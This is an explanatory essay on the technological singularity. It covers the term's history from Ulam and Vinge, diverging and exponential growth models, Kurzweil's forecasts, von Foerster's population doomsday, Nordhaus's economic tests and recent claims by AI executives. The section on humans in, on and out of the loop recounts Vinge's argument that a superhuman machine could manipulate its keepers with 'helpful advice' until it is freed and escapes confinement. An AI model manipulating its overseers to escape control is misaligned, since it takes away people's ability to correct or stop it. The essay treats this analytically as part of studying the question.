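# The technological singularity: what the term means, and whether superhuman AI would leave humans out of the loop

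## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which superhuman intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or control. Superhuman intelligence is intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly all fields, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Writers on the subject usually have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Most of them expect human-level AI to come first, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as a person. Those who use the term disagree about what the singularity would consist of, whether it can happen, and whether people would still have any part in events if it did.

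### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops being well behaved. MathWorld's *Singularity* describes it as a point where an equation or a surface "blows up or becomes degenerate". The simplest example is 1/x, which is 10 when x is 0.1, 1,000 when x is 0.001, and undefined when x is 0. If the variable is time, a function like this has a finite-time singularity. For example, 1/(T − t), where t is the present moment and T is a fixed later date, grows past every limit as t approaches T. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, becomes enormous but has a finite value on every date. An exponential curve of computing power or investment, however steep, is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

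Physicists use the word "singularity" in general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. The most widely accepted criterion is a path that ends, so that a particle following it would have no spacetime left to travel through after a finite time. Black holes typically contain such a singularity at their centre. Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at this singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

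It is disputed whether a singularity in physics is a breakdown of the theory or of the world. Many physicists think only the theory fails, because in most sciences singular behaviour in a model is a sign that the model is inadequate for those conditions. Newton's formula for gravity, for example, gives an infinite value at a point particle, but nobody concludes that the infinity exists in nature. Similarly, a failure to predict technological change reflects the limits of the forecasters and their models. It does not show that anything in the world becomes infinite, or that people cannot interrupt a process they cannot forecast.

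### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's definition

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for human affairs is a sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory, worked on early computing machines and died in February 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not present the words as a direct quotation, so he may have chosen the word "singularity" himself. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Both men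 knew the term, but nothing in the sentence shows that they meant more than a figure of speech, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and, as Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* reports, won the Hugo Award for his science fiction. He said in a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine, writing that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that, as a novelist, he could no longer write a believable story set more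 than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held progress back.

Ten years later he wrote the essay that most later discussion goes back to, for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. He thought that von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, and that normal progress without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. (The futurist Ray Kurzweil later put the pace of technological change at the centre of his definition, which is nearer to Ulam's sentence.)

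Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be sudden. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such mental trials at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. They could also create still more intelligent machines in less time, a process that the British mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. This is a reason to expect acceleration, but it provides no way to work out the rate. Vinge also admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow the event.

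He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the computers on that list are separate from people. Vinge called the contrasting approach intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability with tools, interfaces or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was very likely the easier approach, because human minds already exist and engineers would not first have to work out what a mind is. His examples were modest, such as teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, or the early internet as a tool for joint problem-solving. A singularity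 in Vinge's sense could therefore include people, so a claim that humans will be left out needs its own argument. Amplification did not reassure him either. One of his informal reviewers warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite", in which case only a few people would take part.

Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but the evidence for how much hardware a mind needs was poor. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed, which could mean the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if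 the minority was right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. He also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after the hardware.

### Two loops

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as an input. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. The sound builds into a howl only if each round trip makes it louder. If every trip multiplies the loudness by 1.1, the sound is about 2.6 times as loud after ten trips, whereas a factor of 0.9 leaves about a third of it, and the sound dies away. Even a growing howl levels off once the amplifier reaches full power. A thermostat uses feedback to counteract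 a change, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm so that the temperature returns to the set level.

Arguments about the singularity involve one loop of each kind. In the improvement loop, AI systems help to build better AI systems. This loop works like the microphone, so it accelerates only if each generation adds enough to the ability to build the next. In the oversight loop, which works like the thermostat, people observe what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it.

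People have different jobs in the improvement loop and the oversight loop, and they can leave one while staying in the other. Suppose that a company's AI systems propose the experiments, write the code and train the next model, while a committee of people examines every finished model and can refuse to let it run. People are then out of most of the improvement loop but still in the oversight loop. If engineers instead write every line of a program by hand, release it and never look at what it does, people do all of the improvement and none of the oversight. The two loops also interfere with each other. If the committee needs a week for each model, the company cannot produce approved generations faster than one a week, and anyone in a hurry has a reason to shorten the review.

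### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the standard vocabulary for a person's place in a loop comes from the debate on robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes three common categories. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction. For AI in general, a person in the loop approves each step, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and out of the loop means that nobody does either.

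A human on the loop may have little real control. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The report also cited a US Army lawyer, a supporter of such weapons, who wrote that an operator who merely rubber-stamps each engagement provides no effective oversight. Official terms can hide this difference. According to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the US directive on these weapons used "autonomous weapon system" for weapons both with and without human supervision. A job title or an approval button is therefore little evidence of human control. The person needs enough time and information to make a decision, and the decision has to take effect.

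Forecasts that AI will put "humans out of the loop" are even less precise, because the phrase can have four meanings, and Vinge's essay has a passage for each of them.

**People are not needed.** Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. In AI research, this would mean that improving AI no longer required human labour. It would not necessarily mean that people had lost control, just as passengers can still stop a lift that has no attendant.

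Vinge imagined a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spent one minute reading a request, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan. Vinge called a mind that is human in kind but faster "weakly superhuman." A machine can outpace its supervisors with far less intelligence than that. Human Rights Watch noted in 2012 that many countries already used defence systems that respond automatically to incoming munitions, and nobody would call those systems intelligent.

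**People cannot judge the work.** More time does not help a supervisor who could not understand the result at any speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and people might be in the dog's position with strongly superhuman machines. The analogy overlooks that checking is often easier than doing. A player who cannot explain a chess program's move can still see that the program won. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, relied on people's ability to check when he proposed restricting superhuman machines by rules or physical confinement so that people could examine the results and use them safely.

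**People cannot stop it.** Vinge rejected Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines. He argued that a fast enough machine would eventually give its keepers "helpful advice" that happened to set it free, and that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker than those of less cautious competitors. He also thought competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent, because each advance brings such a great economic and military advantage that outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets there first. So "cannot stop" may mean that the off switch does not work, which is an engineering problem, or that no government or company dares to use it alone.

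### The order in which to take a claim

Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. A company that shows how little of its code people now write has shown something about labour, and its engineers may or may not be able to judge the code or shut the system down. The missile defences show the reverse case, in which people lose the chance to approve each action while the machine is nowhere near human-level. A reader who meets a claim that the singularity is near, has begun or will remove people from the loop can put these questions to it, in this order:

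1. Which definition does the claim rely on: faster technological change, the failure of prediction, superhuman intelligence, or an intelligence explosion?
2. Is the machine superhuman, human-level, or better than people only at certain tasks? If it is human-level, what would take it further?
3. How much of the improvement loop do people still carry out, and could the loop keep accelerating without them?
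4. Could people still check the results, and could they keep up, with help from other machines if necessary?
5. Would people keep the power to stop the process, and would those who held it be willing to use it?

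## Working out which definition a claim relies on

Someone who announces the singularity may mean that technological change is accelerating, that the future has become unpredictable, that machines are improving themselves in a runaway loop, that people have lost control, or that economic growth is about to explode. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers, including Vinge, combine them. Each meaning calls for different evidence, and some contradict each other in their strong forms.

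### Five senses and the evidence for each

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the singularity as accelerating change. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". To support this claim, a forecaster would need a measure of technology, chosen before looking at the data, whose growth rate keeps rising. A growth rate that stayed flat for decades, or fell, would count against it. Hardly anybody disputes that technology changes faster now than it did 500 years ago, but this is not enough to support the claim, because progress could still level off.

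Vinge's definition concerns a limit to prediction. If he was right, forecasts made a fixed time ahead, such as two years, should become less accurate as machines become more capable. Steady or improving accuracy would be evidence against him. A few badly wrong forecasts prove little because, as Sandberg points out, experts are usually bad at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

The best evidence for Good's intelligence explosion would be several generations of machines, each designed by the one before, arriving at shorter and shorter intervals while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. If the speed-up disappears after accounting for extra staff and chips, it came from spending rather than from machines designing better machines. The evidence needed also depends on the type of explosion claimed. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion*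 distinguishes a software explosion, in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating, from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Holding the supply of chips fixed is therefore a fair test of only the software explosion.

The singularity is often defined as the point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. Evidence for this would be cases where people with the authority to stop or reverse a development tried and failed. Successful shutdowns of capable systems, with losses their owners could bear, would count against it. A program does not have to be intelligent to escape control. In 1988 a graduate student released a computer worm that spread to thousands of machines, and he could not recall it. Nobody calls that a singularity, so a claim that uses this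 definition has to be about technological growth as a whole, not one runaway program.

The economist William Nordhaus used the word in a sense that official statistics can test. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) asks whether computing and AI will lift economic growth far above its historical trend. Economy-wide productivity that rose faster every year would be evidence that they had. If growth stays near its usual rate, there has been no economic singularity, even if machines in laboratories are highly capable.

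### Where the senses conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, sorted the debate into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He took the name of one of them, the event horizon, from the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no signal returns. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
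|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being at least as smart, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
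| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until intelligence is far above the human level |

The strong claims tend to contradict each other, although the core claims support each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099. The forecast assumes that prediction still works after that point, which contradicts the event horizon. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. A claim that combines a smooth curve, a date and an unknowable future therefore relies on schools that cannot all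 be right.

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move, but a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still predict that it will win. Likewise, people who know what a superhuman machine is trying to achieve could predict its results without being able to predict its methods.

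Machines could become superhuman even without accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a model, also from Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. If machines start at zero and gain one point a year, and all humans score between 100 and 103, the machines score below every human for a century and then overtake everybody within three years. An observer would see a sudden leap, even though progress was steady and no machine improved itself.

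Some writers use "singularity" to mean the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of a take-off. One study in Sandberg's survey fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint in 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics happened over a century ago. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, with no argument about what follows from it.

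Sandberg also describes limits on what historical data can establish. Long series on technology, population or output can help show whether change is accelerating, which is one sense of "singularity". They can probably neither support nor refute claims that use two other senses, an intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction, because both depend on a kind of machine that did not exist when the data were collected.

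### Growth that diverges and growth that does not

Whether a growing quantity can reach infinity on a particular date depends on how strongly its size feeds back into its growth. Let x be the level of technology, on whatever scale, and let t be the time in years. The expression dx/dt is the speed at which x rises. If technology grows at a steady 10% a year, compounding continuously, then

dx/dt = 0.1x.

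Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = e^(0.1t), which doubles every 6.9 years. After a century x is about 22,000, which is large but still finite, as it would be for any exponential.

Now suppose that better technology also raises the growth rate, so that technology grows at 10% a year when x is 1, 20% when x is 2 and 40% when x is 4. The equation becomes

dx/dt = 0.1x².

The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/x, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 every year. It reaches zero after ten years, so x follows the hyperbola x = 10/(10 − t). x doubles by year 5, again by year 7.5 and again by year 8.75, because each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10, when x diverges.

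| Year | Exponential (0.1x) | Hyperbolic (0.1x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | undefined |

In year 2 the two curves are about 2% apart. Any real measure of technology has a larger error than that, so the early part of a hyperbola is very hard to tell from exponential growth.

Both equations are cases of dx/dt = gx^φ, where g sets the initial pace and φ the strength of the feedback. If φ is below 1, the growth rate declines as x rises. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, and if φ is above 1, x becomes infinite in a finite time. Starting from x = 1, this takes 1/(g(φ − 1)) years. If g is 0.1, that is ten years for φ = 2, a hundred years for φ = 1.1 and a thousand years for φ = 1.01. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his survey is that even small increasing returns can produce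 radical growth. The predicted dates deserve little trust, however, because a slight error in φ can shift them by centuries.

### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns in 2001. It applies to evolutionary processes, among which he counts both biology and technology. Each stage produces more capable methods that help create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself starts to grow. Any single method eventually runs out of potential, as when chip makers can shrink transistors no further. Kurzweil argues that a new method then takes over, which he calls a paradigm shift, and exponential growth continues.

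In Sandberg's reconstruction of the mathematics, the simple version has knowledge speeding up technology and technology adding to knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that computing resources also grow exponentially, and multiplies the two. The result is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If the rate were 10% a year today and doubled every decade, it would be 80% after thirty years and 320% after fifty, but knowledge would never become infinite. Kurzweil chose this deliberately. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he found infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any faster growth. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why growing knowledge should not also speed up the supply of computing resources, which would make the equations diverge. Kurzweil's singularity is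 therefore a period of very fast change, not a mathematical singularity, and it stays finite because of an assumption he could have made differently.

Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029. According to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, he dates the singularity to 2045. He chose that year by extending the curves of computing power per dollar to the point where newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was when he made the forecast. By then he expects people to be merging with their machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

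Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold, and the date depends on it. Every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape on a suitable scale, so there is no point at which the curve suddenly turns upwards. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. With one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by ten years. If each doubling took eighteen months, the original threshold would be reached fifteen years later. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is easier to test. If it comes true, that will be some evidence for his method, but the step from there to superhuman intelligence needs a separate argument.

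Critics have mostly attacked the data used to show acceleration. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, collected turning points in evolution and human history from various sources and estimated how much each had added to the world's complexity. He assumed that a turning point added more complexity the sooner the next one followed. According to Sandberg, Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted best and that the present lies about halfway along it, which would mean a slowdown is ahead. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Modis then criticised Kurzweil's method, the independence of the data and the general assumption of accelerating growth.

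Two people drew opposite conclusions from the same list, which suggests that the list is weak evidence for either. Such lists also favour recent events, because more records survive from recent times and recent events seem more dramatic. The turning points would therefore cluster near the present even if the true rate of change were constant. Sandberg adds that it is easy to pick data points that fit one's expectations, and that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one.

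A harder problem for Kurzweil is that an S-shaped curve looks exponential until late. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, with a ceiling of 1,000, reaches 9.9 after 23 years, when pure exponential growth would have brought it to 10. After 69 years it is at 500, while the exponential curve is at 1,000. Decades of good exponential data therefore give almost no evidence of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Kurzweil can reply that new methods have repeatedly taken over from exhausted ones, but each future replacement needs its own evidence. Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, also gives a reason to think that replacements get harder to find. It holds that first-rate scientific findings increase only with the logarithm of the investment, so exponentially growing budgets produce only linear progress.

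### World population and 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit a diverging curve to real data used human population figures. In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They reasoned that most animals compete for food and space, so their population growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might become better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate would then rise with its size. If the growth rate rises in direct proportion to population, the equation is the hyperbolic one above, with people in place of technology.

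The three authors did not assume direct proportion but let the data decide. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the best fit with

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is nearly a pure hyperbola. The typical error was about 7%. As *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* explains, the figure 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. The margin of error on it was five and a half years, so the exact day was never serious. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

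For three decades the formula did well. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many demographers' projections. Its values compare with the actual population as follows:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

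Sources give different dates for when population growth left the curve, partly because they measure different things. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Sandberg says the curve stopped fitting in 1970, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the change in the late 1970s. But the population itself stayed above the formula's prediction until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK. In 1987, two decades into the slowdown, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby could still publish a comment in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". To stay on the curve in 1993, the population would have had to grow by almost 3% a year, faster than world population has ever grown.

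Population growth fell below the curve because people had fewer children. The formula had no term for the size of family that people want, or for human biology. Under the formula, the population in May 2025 would have had to double within nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite number of people. They called for a control mechanism, which they nicknamed a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, and it fell without any such central mechanism.

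Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that is easy to check by eye. The data follow such a line only after about 1700. A much slower pattern fits the earlier data, so the hyperbola doesn't describe all of human history. The line reaches zero in 2030, which is the year of divergence. Yakovenko says the data departed from the line after 2000. However, his fitted curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, 2.4 billion more than were alive, so the departure must have started earlier. Instead of a divergence, he projects a population peak of 8.2 billion in 2030. The United Nations, which models births and deaths country by country, put the peak in the mid-2080s in its 2024 projections.

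Even the date of divergence was less certain than a single best fit would make it seem. Yakovenko cites an analysis by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 using population data up to 2000. Each year fit the data with a slightly different exponent (0.88, 1.01 or 1.14).

The population curve fitted two thousand years of data and predicted better than the experts for a generation, with growth even running ahead of schedule, but the divergence never happened. Researchers met in Vienna to mark the doomsday, as Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports. In Sandberg's view, a divergence in a growth model probably marks a transition to another kind of growth, or the point near which factors outside the model begin to matter. The model can't be used to predict what the change will be. In this case it was a slowdown, which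 started more than sixty years before the predicted date. If someone fits a hyperbola to AI progress and obtains a date, the fit supports at most the claim that the present pattern will have broken by about then.

### Testing for an economic singularity

Economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, fitted three exponential modes to estimates of world output over two million years, and these appear to match hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first mode, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. The growth rate was roughly constant within each mode, which contradicts Kurzweil's claim of continual acceleration. A hyperbola fitted the data less well. Another jump as large as the previous two would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. Two jumps are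 weak evidence that a third will happen, but they give an idea of what an economic singularity would look like in the statistics.

Nordhaus worked out how growth could accelerate without any change in the pace of invention. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes his simulation, in which labour is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck however good the machines become. Nordhaus set it at 1.25, so capital can take over a growing share of the work. Once capital does nearly everything, output is roughly proportional to capital multiplied by its productivity. Savings turn part of that output into more capital,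 so the capital stock grows faster as productivity rises, and economic growth accelerates with it. In this model no machine is superhuman or improves itself, so an economic singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion.

Nordhaus derived six predictions about which direction economic quantities should move if such a singularity were approaching. For four of them, the best estimates go in the opposite direction. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the tests, gives two examples. Productivity growth should accelerate, but it was slowing, and the share of income going to the owners of capital should approach 100%. Overall, the tests pointed to no singularity before 2100. Nordhaus published these results in 2021, so they cannot settle a claim about the AI systems of 2026, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures. The tests would probably detect an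 approaching singularity late, because a new technology has to spread through the economy before it affects national statistics.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

"The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." This combines Vinge's sense (the event horizon) with Good's (the takeoff). Altman later describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which is Kurzweil's sense, and forecasts systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. These dated forecasts fit badly with Vinge's sense, in which prediction fails past the event horizon.

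The claim about a takeoff is the most substantial part, and Altman offered some evidence for it. Scientists were telling him that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and he called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is AI development in which each round of gains makes it easier to achieve the next. A doubling of productivity, if real, is one gain. To support the claim, Altman would have to show that it led to a second gain, that the second came sooner or was larger, and that OpenAI's extra chips and staff do not explain the difference. In calling the process "larval", he conceded that he could not yet show this.

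In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote on his social network X that people had entered the singularity. A short post leaves the definition open, and what he would have to show depends on which one he had in mind:

- If he meant accelerating change, he would need a growth rate that is itself rising. Without that, an inventor in 1900 could have said the same.
- An economic singularity would require figures for productivity and the capital share that reverse the results Nordhaus found.
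- If he meant superhuman intelligence, he would have to name the machine that has it.

A claim that the singularity has "begun" is also harder to test than a claim that it has "happened". In the worked example, the diverging curve and the harmless one are almost identical at the start, so they are hardest to distinguish by measurement in the early years. To make the claim testable, Musk would have to name a result that should appear within a few years if he is right but would not occur under ordinary exponential growth.

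Later in 2026, Hindustan Times reported that the heads of the big AI companies were warning of a singularity "within reach". The article defines it as a point beyond which machines can improve themselves autonomously at an ever faster rate. This is a forecast, not a claim that the singularity has arrived, and the definition is much clearer than Musk's. It requires both autonomy and acceleration, and evidence for one does not establish the other. Machines might do all the work of improving AI and still make slower progress each year, because the remaining problems are harder. Progress might also speed up while people continue to do an essential part of the work. To support their forecast, the executives would need measurements of both and a reason to expect that the tasks people still do will be automated. The article also advises caution about warnings from such sources, because a prediction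 of doom can serve as a perverse advertisement for the power of a new technology.

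## Telling human-level AI from superhuman intelligence

Vinge's singularity requires a machine with superhuman intelligence. AI companies mostly offer evidence of something less, such as a program that beats people in some fields or one that roughly matches an ordinary person in most of them. The terms are also confusing, because "strong AI" has two unrelated meanings and artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, has several definitions.

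### Two meanings of "strong AI"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer with the right program really has a mind and literally understands things. He had no objection to "weak AI", the thesis that computers are only powerful tools for studying the mind. Kurzweil and other futurists use "strong AI" to describe a machine's ability, meaning that its intelligence matches or exceeds a person's.

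Searle argued against the thesis with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. A computer also only manipulates symbols by formal rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is just one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

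In Searle's Chinese room argument, the room answers questions as well as a native speaker would. If its rules covered every subject, including chip design, the room would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, but in Searle's view it would still have no mind.

A program could also be strong AI in Searle's sense without being human-level AI. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger ate it. Supporters of strong AI held that a program of this kind literally understands the story. If they were right, Searle's strong AI already existed in the 1970s, in a program with nothing like the full range of human ability.

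The singularity depends on machines' ability, not their understanding. A better chip speeds up later research by the same amount whether or not the machine that designed it understood anything. Vinge conflated ability with understanding when he wrote that there might never be a singularity if Searle's critique was valid. That critique, the Chinese room argument, holds that a machine could answer questions without understanding them, but it doesn't limit which questions the machine could answer. Someone could still argue that machines without understanding will always fail at certain tasks, but that is a claim about ability, which tests can check.

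### Faster, more numerous or better

Vinge's essay distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind run at a higher speed, and strong superhumanity is a better mind. The essay's fast-thinking prisoner illustrates the weak kind, which could still be formidable. Vinge guessed that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 years of thinking. His example of a speeded-up dog illustrates the limits of speed. Speed alone would not give the dog any human insight, though Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, although the strong kind was the better guide to the world after a singularity.

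The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding members or organising them better improves it.
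- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

Speed superintelligence is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence to his strong superhumanity. Collective superintelligence resembles the computer networks on his list of routes.

The three forms are good at different tasks. In the reading group's example, someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs work that it can divide, and its members have to spend time communicating. One participant claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the poor organisation of science. Others replied that earlier scientists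 had made the easy discoveries. The figure comes from a forum comment and is weak evidence, but either explanation would be a reason to doubt that a million copies of a human-level AI would do the work of a million separate scientists. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, but that claim would need a separate argument.

Each form would also show up differently in test results. A speed advantage appears in the time taken per task, and a collective advantage in what many copies achieve together. A quality advantage would appear in results that capable people cannot reach no matter how much time they have. A single percentage score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, cannot show which of these advantages a system has.

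### Measuring human-level AI

"Human-level" is ambiguous. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an earlier post in the same series, notes that it can mean doing a task as well as a person at any price, or doing it as well at the same price as a person. A machine that matched a good lawyer but cost ten times as much would be human-level only in the first sense. Cheap machines could also replace most workers while doing lower-quality work. Definitions of AGI differ in similar ways. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on jobs and requires better than average human performance.

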